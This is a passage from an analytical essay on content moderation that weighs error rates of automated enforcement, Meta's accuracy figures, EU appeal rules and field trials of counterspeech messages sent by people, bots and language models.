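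Another reply is that too few people are available to do the work, and that it harms those who do it. Gilbert calls volunteer moderation stressful, unsupported and "profoundly un-fun", and says moderators are overworked. Paid reviewers often work in worse conditions. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, which criticises Meta for cutting its safety teams, nevertheless describes moderation as work that has long depended on underpaid people and "outsourced trauma". This is a good reason to have software screen violent images first, but someone still needs to answer for the results, and one person can do that for a thousand automated removals without having looked at each beforehand.

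Human moderators are also biased and make mistakes. Gilbert admits that the AskHistorians team has banned real people it took for bots. She adds that when members accuse one another of using AI, they often target people who are still learning English or who have disabilities. Software can inherit such biases. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that models trained on human judgements were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive, though newer models may do better.

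Human bias is a serious objection to the claim that people make fairer decisions. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people must answer for decisions, because a biased moderator can at least be confronted, overruled or replaced. AskHistorians lets users appeal when its moderators accuse them of breaking its AI policy. But appeals don't undo all the harm of a false accusation, and Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after one.

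### How many sanctions would be wrong

The practical need for answerable people depends on how often the software is wrong. Imagine a platform with 10 million comments a day, of which 1% break a rule. Its software catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent comments. Each day it issues

- 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 correct sanctions
- 9,900,000 × 0.01 = 99,000 wrongful sanctions.

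About 52% of the sanctions are wrongful, although the software judges nearly 99% of all comments correctly. Innocent comments outnumber breaches by 99 to one, so even a low error rate on them leads to more wrongful sanctions than correct ones.

If *b* is the share of comments in breach, *c* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of innocent comments wrongly flagged, then

wrongful share = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*).

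The table changes only the false-flag rate.

| Innocent comments wrongly flagged | Wrongful sanctions a day | Wrongful share of all sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 49,500 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 1% |

Catching more breaches hardly reduces the share of sanctions that are wrongful. With a false-flag rate of 1%, 50% of sanctions would be wrongful even if the software caught every breach. The share rises when breaches are rarer. If only 0.2% of comments broke a rule, a false-flag rate of 0.1% would make 36% of sanctions wrongful, compared with 10% in the table.

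The same arithmetic would apply to people if they read every comment, but they mostly look at comments that somebody has reported. If half of the reported comments break a rule, a moderator who matches the software by catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable comments would be wrong in only about 1% of sanctions. The software would do equally well if it judged only reported comments. Much of the danger comes from scanning every comment and acting on the result automatically, whether a person or software does the judging.

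### Meta's accuracy figures and its employees' complaints

Meta reports a much smaller share of wrongful removals than the 52% in the example. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), its "precision", the share of removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so 8 or 9% of removals were wrongful. For the share in the example to fall to 9%, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent comment in 1,100.

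Meta also presents its mistakes as a share of everything people post, which makes them look much rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items produced that quarter. If the total were 200 billion, there could still have been up to 200 million wrongful removals in three months. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes in the following quarter, which is more damage than a prejudiced moderator could do so quickly.

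The averages may also hide poor results on difficult content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only half of 8 million removals for violence were, overall precision would still be 91%. The overall figure therefore couldn't rule out such a poor record on violence, though nothing suggests that Meta's is that bad.

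Meta also checks its own enforcement. Its *Precision* (2025) describes how people label samples of the content Meta has acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. They judge only whether a post broke Meta's rules, so the resulting precision figure doesn't measure whether the rule was reasonable or whether the user got a fair hearing.

In November 2026 Meta compared its newer AI systems with people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the Guardian that, in the latest tests, the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. In the example, these changes would raise the number of correct sanctions from 90,000 to 99,000 and lower the number of wrongful ones from 99,000 to about 86,000, so the wrongful share would fall from 52% to 47%. If 9% of the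 sanctions people imposed had been wrongful, that share would fall to about 7%. This would be a real improvement, but many people would still have a justified complaint.

Meta made the statement in response to complaints from its own employees, who told the Guardian that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. One employee, who called the situation "a mess", had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

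Both accounts could be true. An average can improve while results get worse for smaller languages or ambiguous posts, and none of Meta's figures measure how hard it is to get a mistake corrected. The employees spoke anonymously while their employer was cutting jobs like theirs, and Meta has an interest in reporting success. The complaint about missing teams is especially relevant to this view because, if it is accurate, Meta may be making fewer mistakes while losing the people who could answer for them.

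Nobody outside Meta seems to have published a test of the new systems. The Oversight Board is best placed to do so because it has confidential access. Its October inquiry covers how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how well they handle less widely used languages, and how outsiders should test and audit them. The Board plans a report with guidance for the whole industry, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

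In a submission, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warns that models may miss hatred in coded language, such as a juice-box emoji that stands for "Jews". Fewer wrongful removals would do little for the people such posts target, who also need someone to complain to.

In March, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) had already urged Meta, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, to publish its test results. They also called for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating. Their position allows AI to enforce the rules as long as the company answers to someone outside it.

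### What European law requires

European Union law, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), allows software to impose a sanction by itself but gives people a role when the user complains.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The service must identify the rule and the facts behind its decision, explain how to contest it, and, where applicable, disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. Services don't have to give this statement to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

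Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

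These duties have gaps. Small companies are exempt from Article 20, though not from Article 17. The Act defines content moderation as something that service providers do, so it is unclear how far the duties cover a volunteer like Petra. Article 20 also leaves open how much a person must do. An employee who approves a model's recommendation every few seconds may count as supervising it, but has barely considered any user's case.

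Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of all kinds. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

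Losing one comment on a cycling forum probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account that provides someone's income may well be. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied the article to X's automatic restriction of an account that the researcher Danny Mekić used for his work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

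The Commission can fine platforms that break the DSA up to 6% of their global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026). In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram let users appeal but did not let them explain their appeals or support them with evidence.

### What appeals reveal

Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users appeal. In the DSA's first two years, they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate may be rising. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million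 complaints.

This does not mean that 30 or 39% of all sanctions are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If 9% of sanctions were wrongful, as Meta's figure for Facebook implies, and wrongly sanctioned users were a little over four times as likely to appeal as other sanctioned users, 30% of appeals would be justified. The reversal rate and Meta's precision figures are therefore compatible, but neither measures how many wrongly sanctioned users gave up on appealing.

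Maynard's total comes to about 246,000 complaints a day. A reviewer who spent two and a half minutes on each could handle about 190 in eight hours, so about 1,300 people working each day could review them all. That is a modest number for an industry of this size. The volume of posts is a good reason to automate first decisions, but not appeals.

Independent reviewers disagree with platforms even more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies under Article 21, reports on disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals for which it could examine the content. For removals under rules on harassment and bullying, which would cover a comment like Tomas's, it overturned 17 of 40. It sided with users in 63% of disputes over content a platform had left up. Users chose to bring all these cases, and the report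 doesn't separate decisions by software from decisions by people. The figures are good evidence that platforms make many correctable mistakes, but they aren't good evidence that software makes more of them than people do.

Better official data could help settle that question. The European Commission expects platforms' reports to include the error rates of their automated systems, and since July 2025 platforms have had to use a standard format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in that format against 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms had sent to a public database. All eight had problems with consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database entries. Earlier studies had found that Facebook, Instagram and X described decisions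 in the database as not fully automated while reporting heavy use of fully automated moderation elsewhere, so outsiders can't reliably tell which decisions a machine made alone.

Appeals Centre Europe's record on suspended accounts supports the accountability view most directly. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and asked the platforms for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. The platforms provided the content it needed in fewer than 150 cases. Sometimes they replied that they couldn't find the post, and sometimes they sent only the user's profile text. When a platform doesn't produce the content, the Centre finds for the user by default, but the platform doesn't have to restore the account. Many users therefore won their cases without learning what they were accused of doing.

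## Does the wording or the speaker do the work?

Somebody on the cycling forum still has to decide what the message to Tomas should say and who should send it. If its effect depends mostly on the wording, the moderators could test a dozen messages and have software send the best one to everyone who breaks the rule. If it depends mostly on who sends it, the same message would be much less effective from an account nobody knows, and the moderators would do better to ask a popular cyclist to talk to Tomas.

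Munger kept the message the same and varied who seemed to be sending it. Most of the trials below vary the message and keep the senders similar, so they can show which wording works best from a stranger, which is what a machine with an invented profile usually is. A different message might work best from a friend, so these trials can't show that the speaker is unimportant.

### Empathy, humour and warnings on Twitter

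Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted a xenophobic or racist tweet between November 2020 and January 2021. A control group of 538 got no message. The researchers assigned the others to one of three public replies, which they sent within a day from six accounts that revealed nothing about the sender's gender, ethnicity or nationality:

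- Empathy (259 users): it really hurts African Americans, for example, to see people use such language.
- Warning (269 users): your friends and family can see this tweet too.
- Humour (284 users): a picture of an animal with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting".

Only the empathy message had much effect. Over four weeks, users who received it sent on average 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group (0.10 standard deviations, *p* = 0.056). They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet (*p* = 0.009). A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the message had no effect. Correcting for the number of outcomes raises the two values to 0.112 and 0.053, so neither result is secure by itself. However, a joint test of four outcomes did find an effect of empathy (*p* = 0.017).

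Users in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, or roughly 70 for each xenophobic tweet avoided. The xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly. This pattern looks at least as much like withdrawal as compliance. Hangartner and colleagues ask future researchers to watch for "chilling" effects.

A year later, some of the same researchers looked more closely at empathy. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets, most of them probably in the United States. They left 632 alone and sent the rest one of four messages, again from neutral accounts run by people:

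- Traditional perspective-taking (337 users): imagine reading this as, say, an Asian American.
- Analogical perspective-taking (357 users): think of the last time someone attacked you on Twitter, because that is how this feels.
- Perspective-getting (399 users): my Asian-American friend gets tweets like this, and they hurt every time.
- Disapproval (377 users): you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this.

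In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after the three perspective messages combined. The second increase remains significant after correction (*p* = 0.012). Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's tweets and 0.3% of the tweets in both treated groups, but neither difference was significant. Gennaro and colleagues found little sign that people tweeted less overall, so withdrawal is less of a concern than in the earlier trial.

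Testing whether wording matters, though, requires comparing the messages with each other. Analogical perspective-taking had the largest advantage over disapproval, at 0.13 standard deviations more deletions, but even this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10). With 350 to 400 users per message, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Gennaro and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a perspective-taking message gets more tweets deleted than no message, but weak evidence that it works better than a message of disapproval.

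The perspective-getting message was the most similar to the earlier trial's empathy reply, but it raised deletions by only about three percentage points, while the empathy reply raised them by more than eight. The difference could be due to chance, and the earlier figure was probably too high, since effects found in small trials tend to be overestimates.

The researchers' replies may also have influenced onlookers. Xenophobic tweets in the control group got an average of 1.98 likes over four weeks, while those that received a perspective message got 0.91 (*p* = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Gennaro and colleagues counted a deleted tweet as having no likes, but the messages led to fewer than four extra deletions per hundred tweets, so deletion alone is unlikely to have halved the average. Of the 418 replies the tweets' senders wrote to the researchers' accounts, only 13 were apologies,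 while 180 repeated the insult or attacked the account.

### Generic and tailored replies on X

Unlike a stock message, a language model can tailor its reply to a post. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether this helps in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. In June and July 2024, they found users who had posted hateful content on X and randomly assigned them to receive one of four replies or none. After exclusions, 2,664 users remained.

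The replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences such as lost jobs and damaged reputations. Each kind had five generic versions written in advance, plus tailored versions that Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote based on the post. The researchers sent all of them from accounts with unisex English names and a history of harmless posts about topics like sunsets. They did not tell users that a model had written some of the replies.

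The table gives the averages for each group. The last column is the change in a toxicity score from the two weeks before the reply to the two weeks after it.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
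| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between users, such as how often they had posted hateful content before. The generic warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11%, compared with no reply (*p* = 0.022). Users who got the tailored warning made 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one (*p* = 0.032). Deletions were less common after empathetic replies than after no reply, by 2.6 percentage points for the generic version (*p* = 0.055) and 2.9 for the tailored one (*p* = 0.035). Tailored empathy was followed by more toxic posts than generic empathy (*p* = 0.048).

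Neither tailored message significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply, so "backfire" is a strong word for these results. The tailored warning did worse than the generic one, which is a reason to prefer the generic warning but doesn't show that the tailored one did harm. Deletions did fall below the control group's level with the model's empathy message, but the generic empathy message did almost as badly, so the appeal to empathy seems a likelier cause than the model.

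### Why 0.022 is weaker than it looks

Four replies and three outcomes make twelve comparisons with the control group. Suppose that no reply had any effect. Each comparison would still have a 5% chance of producing a *p*-value below 0.05. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. The generic warning's p-value of 0.022 is about five times that. It would still be too high if we counted only the three outcomes for that one reply, which would set the threshold at 0.017.

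The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when comparisons overlap as these do, so an effect that doesn't survive it may still be real. The generic warning might well reduce hateful posts a little, but a platform that adopted it on this evidence would be relying on the best of twelve results.

The difference between the two warnings has the same problem. Bär and colleagues made six comparisons between tailored and generic replies, so the significance threshold would be 0.008. The difference was also no longer significant (*p* = 0.107) when they allowed the effect to vary between ordinary users and paying subscribers. That result covers only the ordinary users, so it is based on fewer people, but a solid effect would probably have remained significant.

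The trial's best evidence that wording matters may be a comparison that Bär and colleagues do not report. About 6.5% of users deleted their post after a warning of either kind, against 3.8% after an appeal to empathy. The senders were the same, and if the groups were equal in size, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. The comparison deserves some caution because it was chosen after the results were known. Warnings also did no better overall than sending no message, so the comparison is mostly evidence about which wording to avoid.

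The trial also doesn't show why the tailored warnings did worse. The generic ones mostly appealed to self-interest, pointing out that employers may see a post and that posts stay online for a long time. The example warnings from the model typically began by telling users that their language was harmful and offensive, and only then mentioned their reputation. Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognised the text as machine-written and felt deceived, but they didn't ask the users. Users may instead have disliked the accusation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test tailored warnings written by people and generic ones written by a model.

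### Other language models and longer conversations

Llama 3 is an old model, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models could do. But Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference in its replies. There seems to be no published field trial of how hateful users behave after a reply from a more recent model.

Newer work measures other things. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) argues for tailoring replies and criticises most existing systems for responding mainly to the toxic message, with little attention to the conversation or the person. That criticism applies to Bär and colleagues' trial, because Llama 3 worked from the post alone. On the cycling forum, a model given the background to the quarrel over electric bikes might answer Tomas's actual grievance. But a persuasive reply does not necessarily change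 what its recipient posts later.

In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), researchers had a language model answer 27 hateful statements in eight styles, which differed in sentence type, tone and intent. They studied how the replies affected bystanders rather than the people who write such statements.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested wording in conversations, where it has a much better chance of having an effect than in a single reply. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven large subreddits and invited users whose toxic comments the moderators had removed to talk privately with a chatbot. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. Some were in a control group that consented but had no conversation. The others each talked to one of five chatbots built on OpenAI's models. The chatbots' approaches included telling stories, appealing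 to the group's norms and encouraging self-reflection.

The approach clearly affected the conversations. Overall, 21% of conversations included some hostility and 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour, but with some approaches hostility was as low as 11% and reflection as high as 38%. Some people expressed remorse or said they wanted to change. But none of the five chatbots significantly reduced toxic behaviour over the following month.

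Foote and colleagues suggest that the best conversations were with people who were already unlikely to be toxic again. The trial was also fairly small. With six equal groups of about 150, it could reliably detect a single chatbot's effect only if that effect was at least about 0.32 standard deviations, three times what Hangartner and colleagues found for empathy. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives good reason not to judge a message by how nicely people respond to it.

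### Corrections that make other posts worse

A gentle message can have side effects. For *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving them links to fact-checking websites. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the replies came from automated accounts that looked human and had at least 1,000 followers. The accounts worded their replies gently, saying they were "uncertain about this article" and had found a page where the fact-checking site Snopes called the headline false.

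In the 24 hours after being corrected, users retweeted news sources that were about 1% less accurate and over 1% more partisan, and the language in their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to social worries such as embarrassment. This shift would show up in retweets because people give them less thought.

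Mosleh and colleagues also varied the speaker's apparent party. The effects were slightly larger when the correction came from an account on the user's own side. This fits poorly with the view that people take correction best from their in-group, though a rebuke from one's own side may be more embarrassing. If so, the audience matters as well as the wording and the speaker, and a private message to Tomas might avoid the problem whoever sent it.

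*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) compared styles of correction and concluded that style made minimal difference. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) examined when people engage with a correction instead of ignoring it. Early results from that project suggested that people are more likely to engage if they have even a slight prior connection to the person correcting them, but gave no evidence that they are more likely to ignore someone from the other party.

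### Replies that nobody designed

Researchers write careful messages, while ordinary users often write angry ones. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), a study of 25 hate-based subreddits, suggested that the angry ones might work better. It found that polite replies did little to discourage newcomers, while hostile replies made them about 10% more likely to leave.

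The researchers have since enlarged the study, and the result has changed. The current version, *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024), covers 104 hate subreddits. It compares 16,513 matched sets of three newcomers who had used hate speech in their first comment. In each set, one newcomer got counterspeech, one got another kind of reply and one got no reply. The researchers matched the newcomers on what they wrote, how busy the thread was, their earlier activity on Reddit and other factors.

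Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers who got counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread of the same subreddit. The figure was the same when they excluded toxic counterspeech. Toxic counterspeech alone had no significant effect on whether newcomers stayed, but it drew more toxic replies within the thread. So little of the case for hostility remains, and non-toxic counterspeech now seems to have a small effect.

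Leaving counts as success here, though on the cycling forum it would count as withdrawal. Hickey and colleagues can't tell whether the people who left had changed their minds or moved to a friendlier site. The replies also weren't assigned at random, so people may have argued with newcomers who already seemed out of place in ways the matching didn't account for.

Observational evidence from German Twitter also supports restraint. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examines more than 130,000 discussions over four years from 2015. Plain opinions without insults, even ones not based on facts, were followed by the least hate and toxicity. Software could easily copy that style, but the people who wrote those tweets may have differed in many other ways from those who wrote insults.

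### Why the results disagree

The table sets these studies beside the two earlier trials that bear most directly on the question.

| Study | Platform and year | Sender | Message | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | Twitter, 2015 | White or black man, many or few followers | Same rebuke from all | Daily uses of a slur, first week | −0.26 for white man with many followers; others not significant |
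| Siegel and Badaan | Twitter, 2018 | One persona | Shared religion, endorsed by elites | Anti-Shia tweets, days 15–30 | −6.4 |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Twitter, 2020–21 | Neutral strangers | Empathy | Xenophobic tweets, four weeks | −1.3 (*p* = 0.056) |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Twitter, 2020–21 | Neutral strangers | Empathy | Deletion of the tweet | +8.4 points |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Twitter, 2021–22 | Neutral strangers | Three perspective messages | Deletion of the tweet | +3.6 points |
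| Bär and colleagues | X, 2024 | Neutral strangers | Generic warning | Hateful posts, two weeks | −1.03 |
| Bär and colleagues | X, 2024 | Neutral strangers | Tailored instead of generic warning | Hateful posts, two weeks | +0.84 |
| Bär and colleagues | X, 2024 | Neutral strangers | Empathy, generic or tailored | Deletion of the post | −2.6 or −2.9 points |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Twitter, published 2021 | Human-looking bots of either party | Polite correction | Quality of retweeted news, 24 hours | About −1% |
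| Foote and colleagues | Reddit, 2023–24 | AI chatbots | Private conversation, five approaches | Toxic behaviour, one month | Not significant |
| Hickey and colleagues | Reddit, observational | Ordinary users | Any counterspeech | Posting again in the hate subreddit | −2.0 points |

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. If empathy really reduces xenophobic tweets by 0.10 standard deviations, an exact repeat of Hangartner and colleagues' trial would find a significant reduction just under half the time, so one well-run trial of a message could easily find a significant reduction while another did not.

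Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the trials' results on deletion, however. Perspective messages raised deletions by 3.6 points in Gennaro and colleagues' trial, while generic empathy messages lowered them by 2.6 points in Bär and colleagues'. The gap of 6.2 points is more than three times its standard error of about 1.8.

One possible explanation is the wording, because researchers use the same label for quite different messages. Hangartner and colleagues' empathy reply only named the group that the tweet had hurt, while Bär and colleagues' generic version named no group and urged users to "build a kinder world". Their generic warnings, which mentioned job prospects and legal action, were also more alarming than the reminder about friends and family. But the wording can't explain everything, since Llama 3's empathy replies did mention the groups under attack and did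 no better at getting posts deleted.

The platform had also changed. Bär and colleagues point to reports that X had become more hostile since its sale, and suggest that users faced fewer repercussions for their posts. An appeal to other people's feelings may work badly where cruelty has become normal. A warning about employers might work better, because employers don't follow the platform's norms.

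The users were different too. Bär and colleagues searched for slurs, but also for words such as "nazi" and "parasite", and one of the posts they answered read "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI". Someone who writes that is probably attacking a politician rather than a minority, and a plea for empathy may seem irrelevant. Users in their control group averaged nine hateful posts out of at most 100 collected per user, while only 0.6% of tweets in Gennaro and colleagues' control group were xenophobic. Much of that difference must come from how each team defined and detected hate, which is a further reason not to compare their effects directly.

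Deleting a post takes a second and may reflect remorse, embarrassment or fear of an employer, whereas posting less hate for a month requires a change of habit. A message could easily achieve one outcome without the other, as the perspective messages seem to have done.

### What a crossed trial would show

To find out whether a reply's effect comes from its wording or its speaker, researchers would have to vary both in the same trial. In the simplest version, users who break the cycling forum's rule against abuse could get either an appeal to empathy or a warning, from either a well-known cyclist or a stranger. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers for how many abusive comments each reply prevents per user.

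| What matters | Empathy from cyclist | Warning from cyclist | Empathy from stranger | Warning from stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the speaker | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The right words from the right speaker | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forum can have a machine send the empathy message and expect the same benefit only if the wording alone matters.

Separate trials could miss the difference between those two cases, because the bottom two rows differ only in what happens when the cyclist sends the warning. A trial that used only strangers, as Hangartner, Gennaro and Bär and their colleagues did, would cover only the last two columns, which are identical in both rows. A trial in the style of Munger's, which sent only the empathy message, would show that the cyclist prevents three comments and the stranger one, again in both rows.

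Such a trial would need about 3,100 users to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two messages, averaged over both speakers. It would need about 12,500, nearly five times as many as Bär and colleagues had, to detect that having the right speaker improves one message's effect by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other's. A platform could find that many rule-breakers in a day, but an outside research team would struggle to recruit them.

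No published field trial appears to have tested the same set of wordings with different speakers. Hangartner and colleagues called for research on how wording and speaker interact. Siegel and Badaan came close by adding an elite endorsement to a message, but the same persona sent every version.

Even a crossed trial would not completely separate the effect of the wording from that of the speaker, because people also infer who is speaking from the wording. The perspective-getting message mentions "my Asian-American friend", which presents the sender as someone with friends and colleagues, quite possibly a member of the user's own group. A machine has no such friend, so it could send that message only by lying or by quoting a real person. It could honestly ask Tomas to remember the last time someone attacked him, and in Gennaro and colleagues' trial that message did at least as well.

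## Does knowing that the enforcer is a machine change behaviour?

If the cycling forum has software send the same warning to everyone who breaks the rule against abuse, the moderators still have to decide whose name to put on it. They could sign it "ForumBot, an automated moderator" or "Petra, moderator". People who favour impersonal enforcement expect the warning to work better from ForumBot. People who think compliance depends on the speaker expect it to work worse, because ForumBot is not a fellow cyclist.

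### What a clean test needs

A clean test gives every user the same text and the same sanction, equally fast, and varies at random only whether they think a machine or a person is responsible. The *label effect* is then

label effect = average outcome with the machine label − average outcome with the human label.

Suppose the forum warns 2,000 users, half as ForumBot and half as Petra. Over the next month, the ForumBot group commits an average of 0.30 further breaches per user and the Petra group 0.36, so the label effect is −0.06, in ForumBot's favour. A third group that got no warning would show how large that difference is relative to the effect of a warning. If that group averaged 0.50 breaches, ForumBot's warning would prevent 0.20 breaches per user and Petra's 0.14, or 70% as many. The moderators would also have to count ordinary comments, to check whether warned users were taking part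 less.

Comparing real bots with real moderators measures something else:

observed gap = label effect + difference in cases + difference in wording and timing.

The lead that bots had in Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data is an observed gap of this kind.

Users also have to notice the label for it to affect them, just as the users in Munger's study had to open a profile to see its follower count. If a label seems to have no effect, researchers have to ask users whom they thought they were dealing with to find out whether they had read it at all.

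One of the two labels is usually false, which may be why such tests are rare outside the laboratory. A forum could avoid lying by having both Petra and the software review every case and naming only one of them.

No published field trial seems to have varied whether people are told that a rebuke, warning or removal came from a machine. Some surveys vary what people are told about the enforcer, but they measure opinions. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), people rated the handling of reported posts as about equally consistent whether or not they read that a bot had reviewed the report (5.55 and 5.54). The closest evidence on behaviour comes from laboratory games in which players can fine each other.

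### Punishment by computers and orders from robots

In *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance*, Makwana, Grön and colleagues (2015) had 47 male students split 100 units of money with a partner in each of 24 rounds. In half of the rounds, the partner could punish a stingy split, taking five units from the student for each unit the partner spent. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the students that other people had chosen the punishments in an earlier experiment, and told the other half that a computer would imitate those people. Both groups faced practically the same punishments for the same splits.

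Students gave more when they could be punished, whether by humans or by a computer. The reported test statistics imply that this was true of all 23 students who faced human punishers and all 21 in the main analysis who faced the computer. The amounts they gave did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.49).

With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The comparison also appears to leave out two students who never gave anything. Both had faced the computer, so they may be the people a machine's threat doesn't influence, though two is too few to tell. The human punishers had made their choices earlier and were not present, so they may have seemed almost as remote as the computer.

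In brain scans, two regions became more strongly coupled when the students faced punishment by a person, but not when they faced punishment by a computer. One region is involved in thinking about other people's minds and the other in weighing up options. The students may have reached similar decisions in different ways, by imagining a person's reaction in one case and calculating the penalty in the other.

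*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,988 people played a *public goods game* in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, every player got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token put in returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it but 1.6 to the group as a whole. All the players were human, but some believed that their three partners were machines. Any difference between the two kinds of group should therefore come from the label and how people reacted to it.

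In some versions, players could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from someone or to give someone 12. The table shows how much more people contributed when they thought their partners were human.

| What players could do after each round | Gap in contributions, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Nothing; they saw each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
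| Reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

People contributed less when they thought their partners were machines, which researchers call the *machine penalty*. But according to Makovi and colleagues, the possibility of punishment raised contributions by about the same amount whether partners were labelled human or machine. This second result is more relevant to enforcement.

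Players hardly ever carried out the threat, punishing on 2% of occasions when they thought their partners were human and on about 4% when they thought their partners were machines. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the prospect of punishment, but provides little evidence of how they behave after a supposed machine has fined them. The researchers also recruited people for different conditions on different days, which is a little weaker than random assignment.

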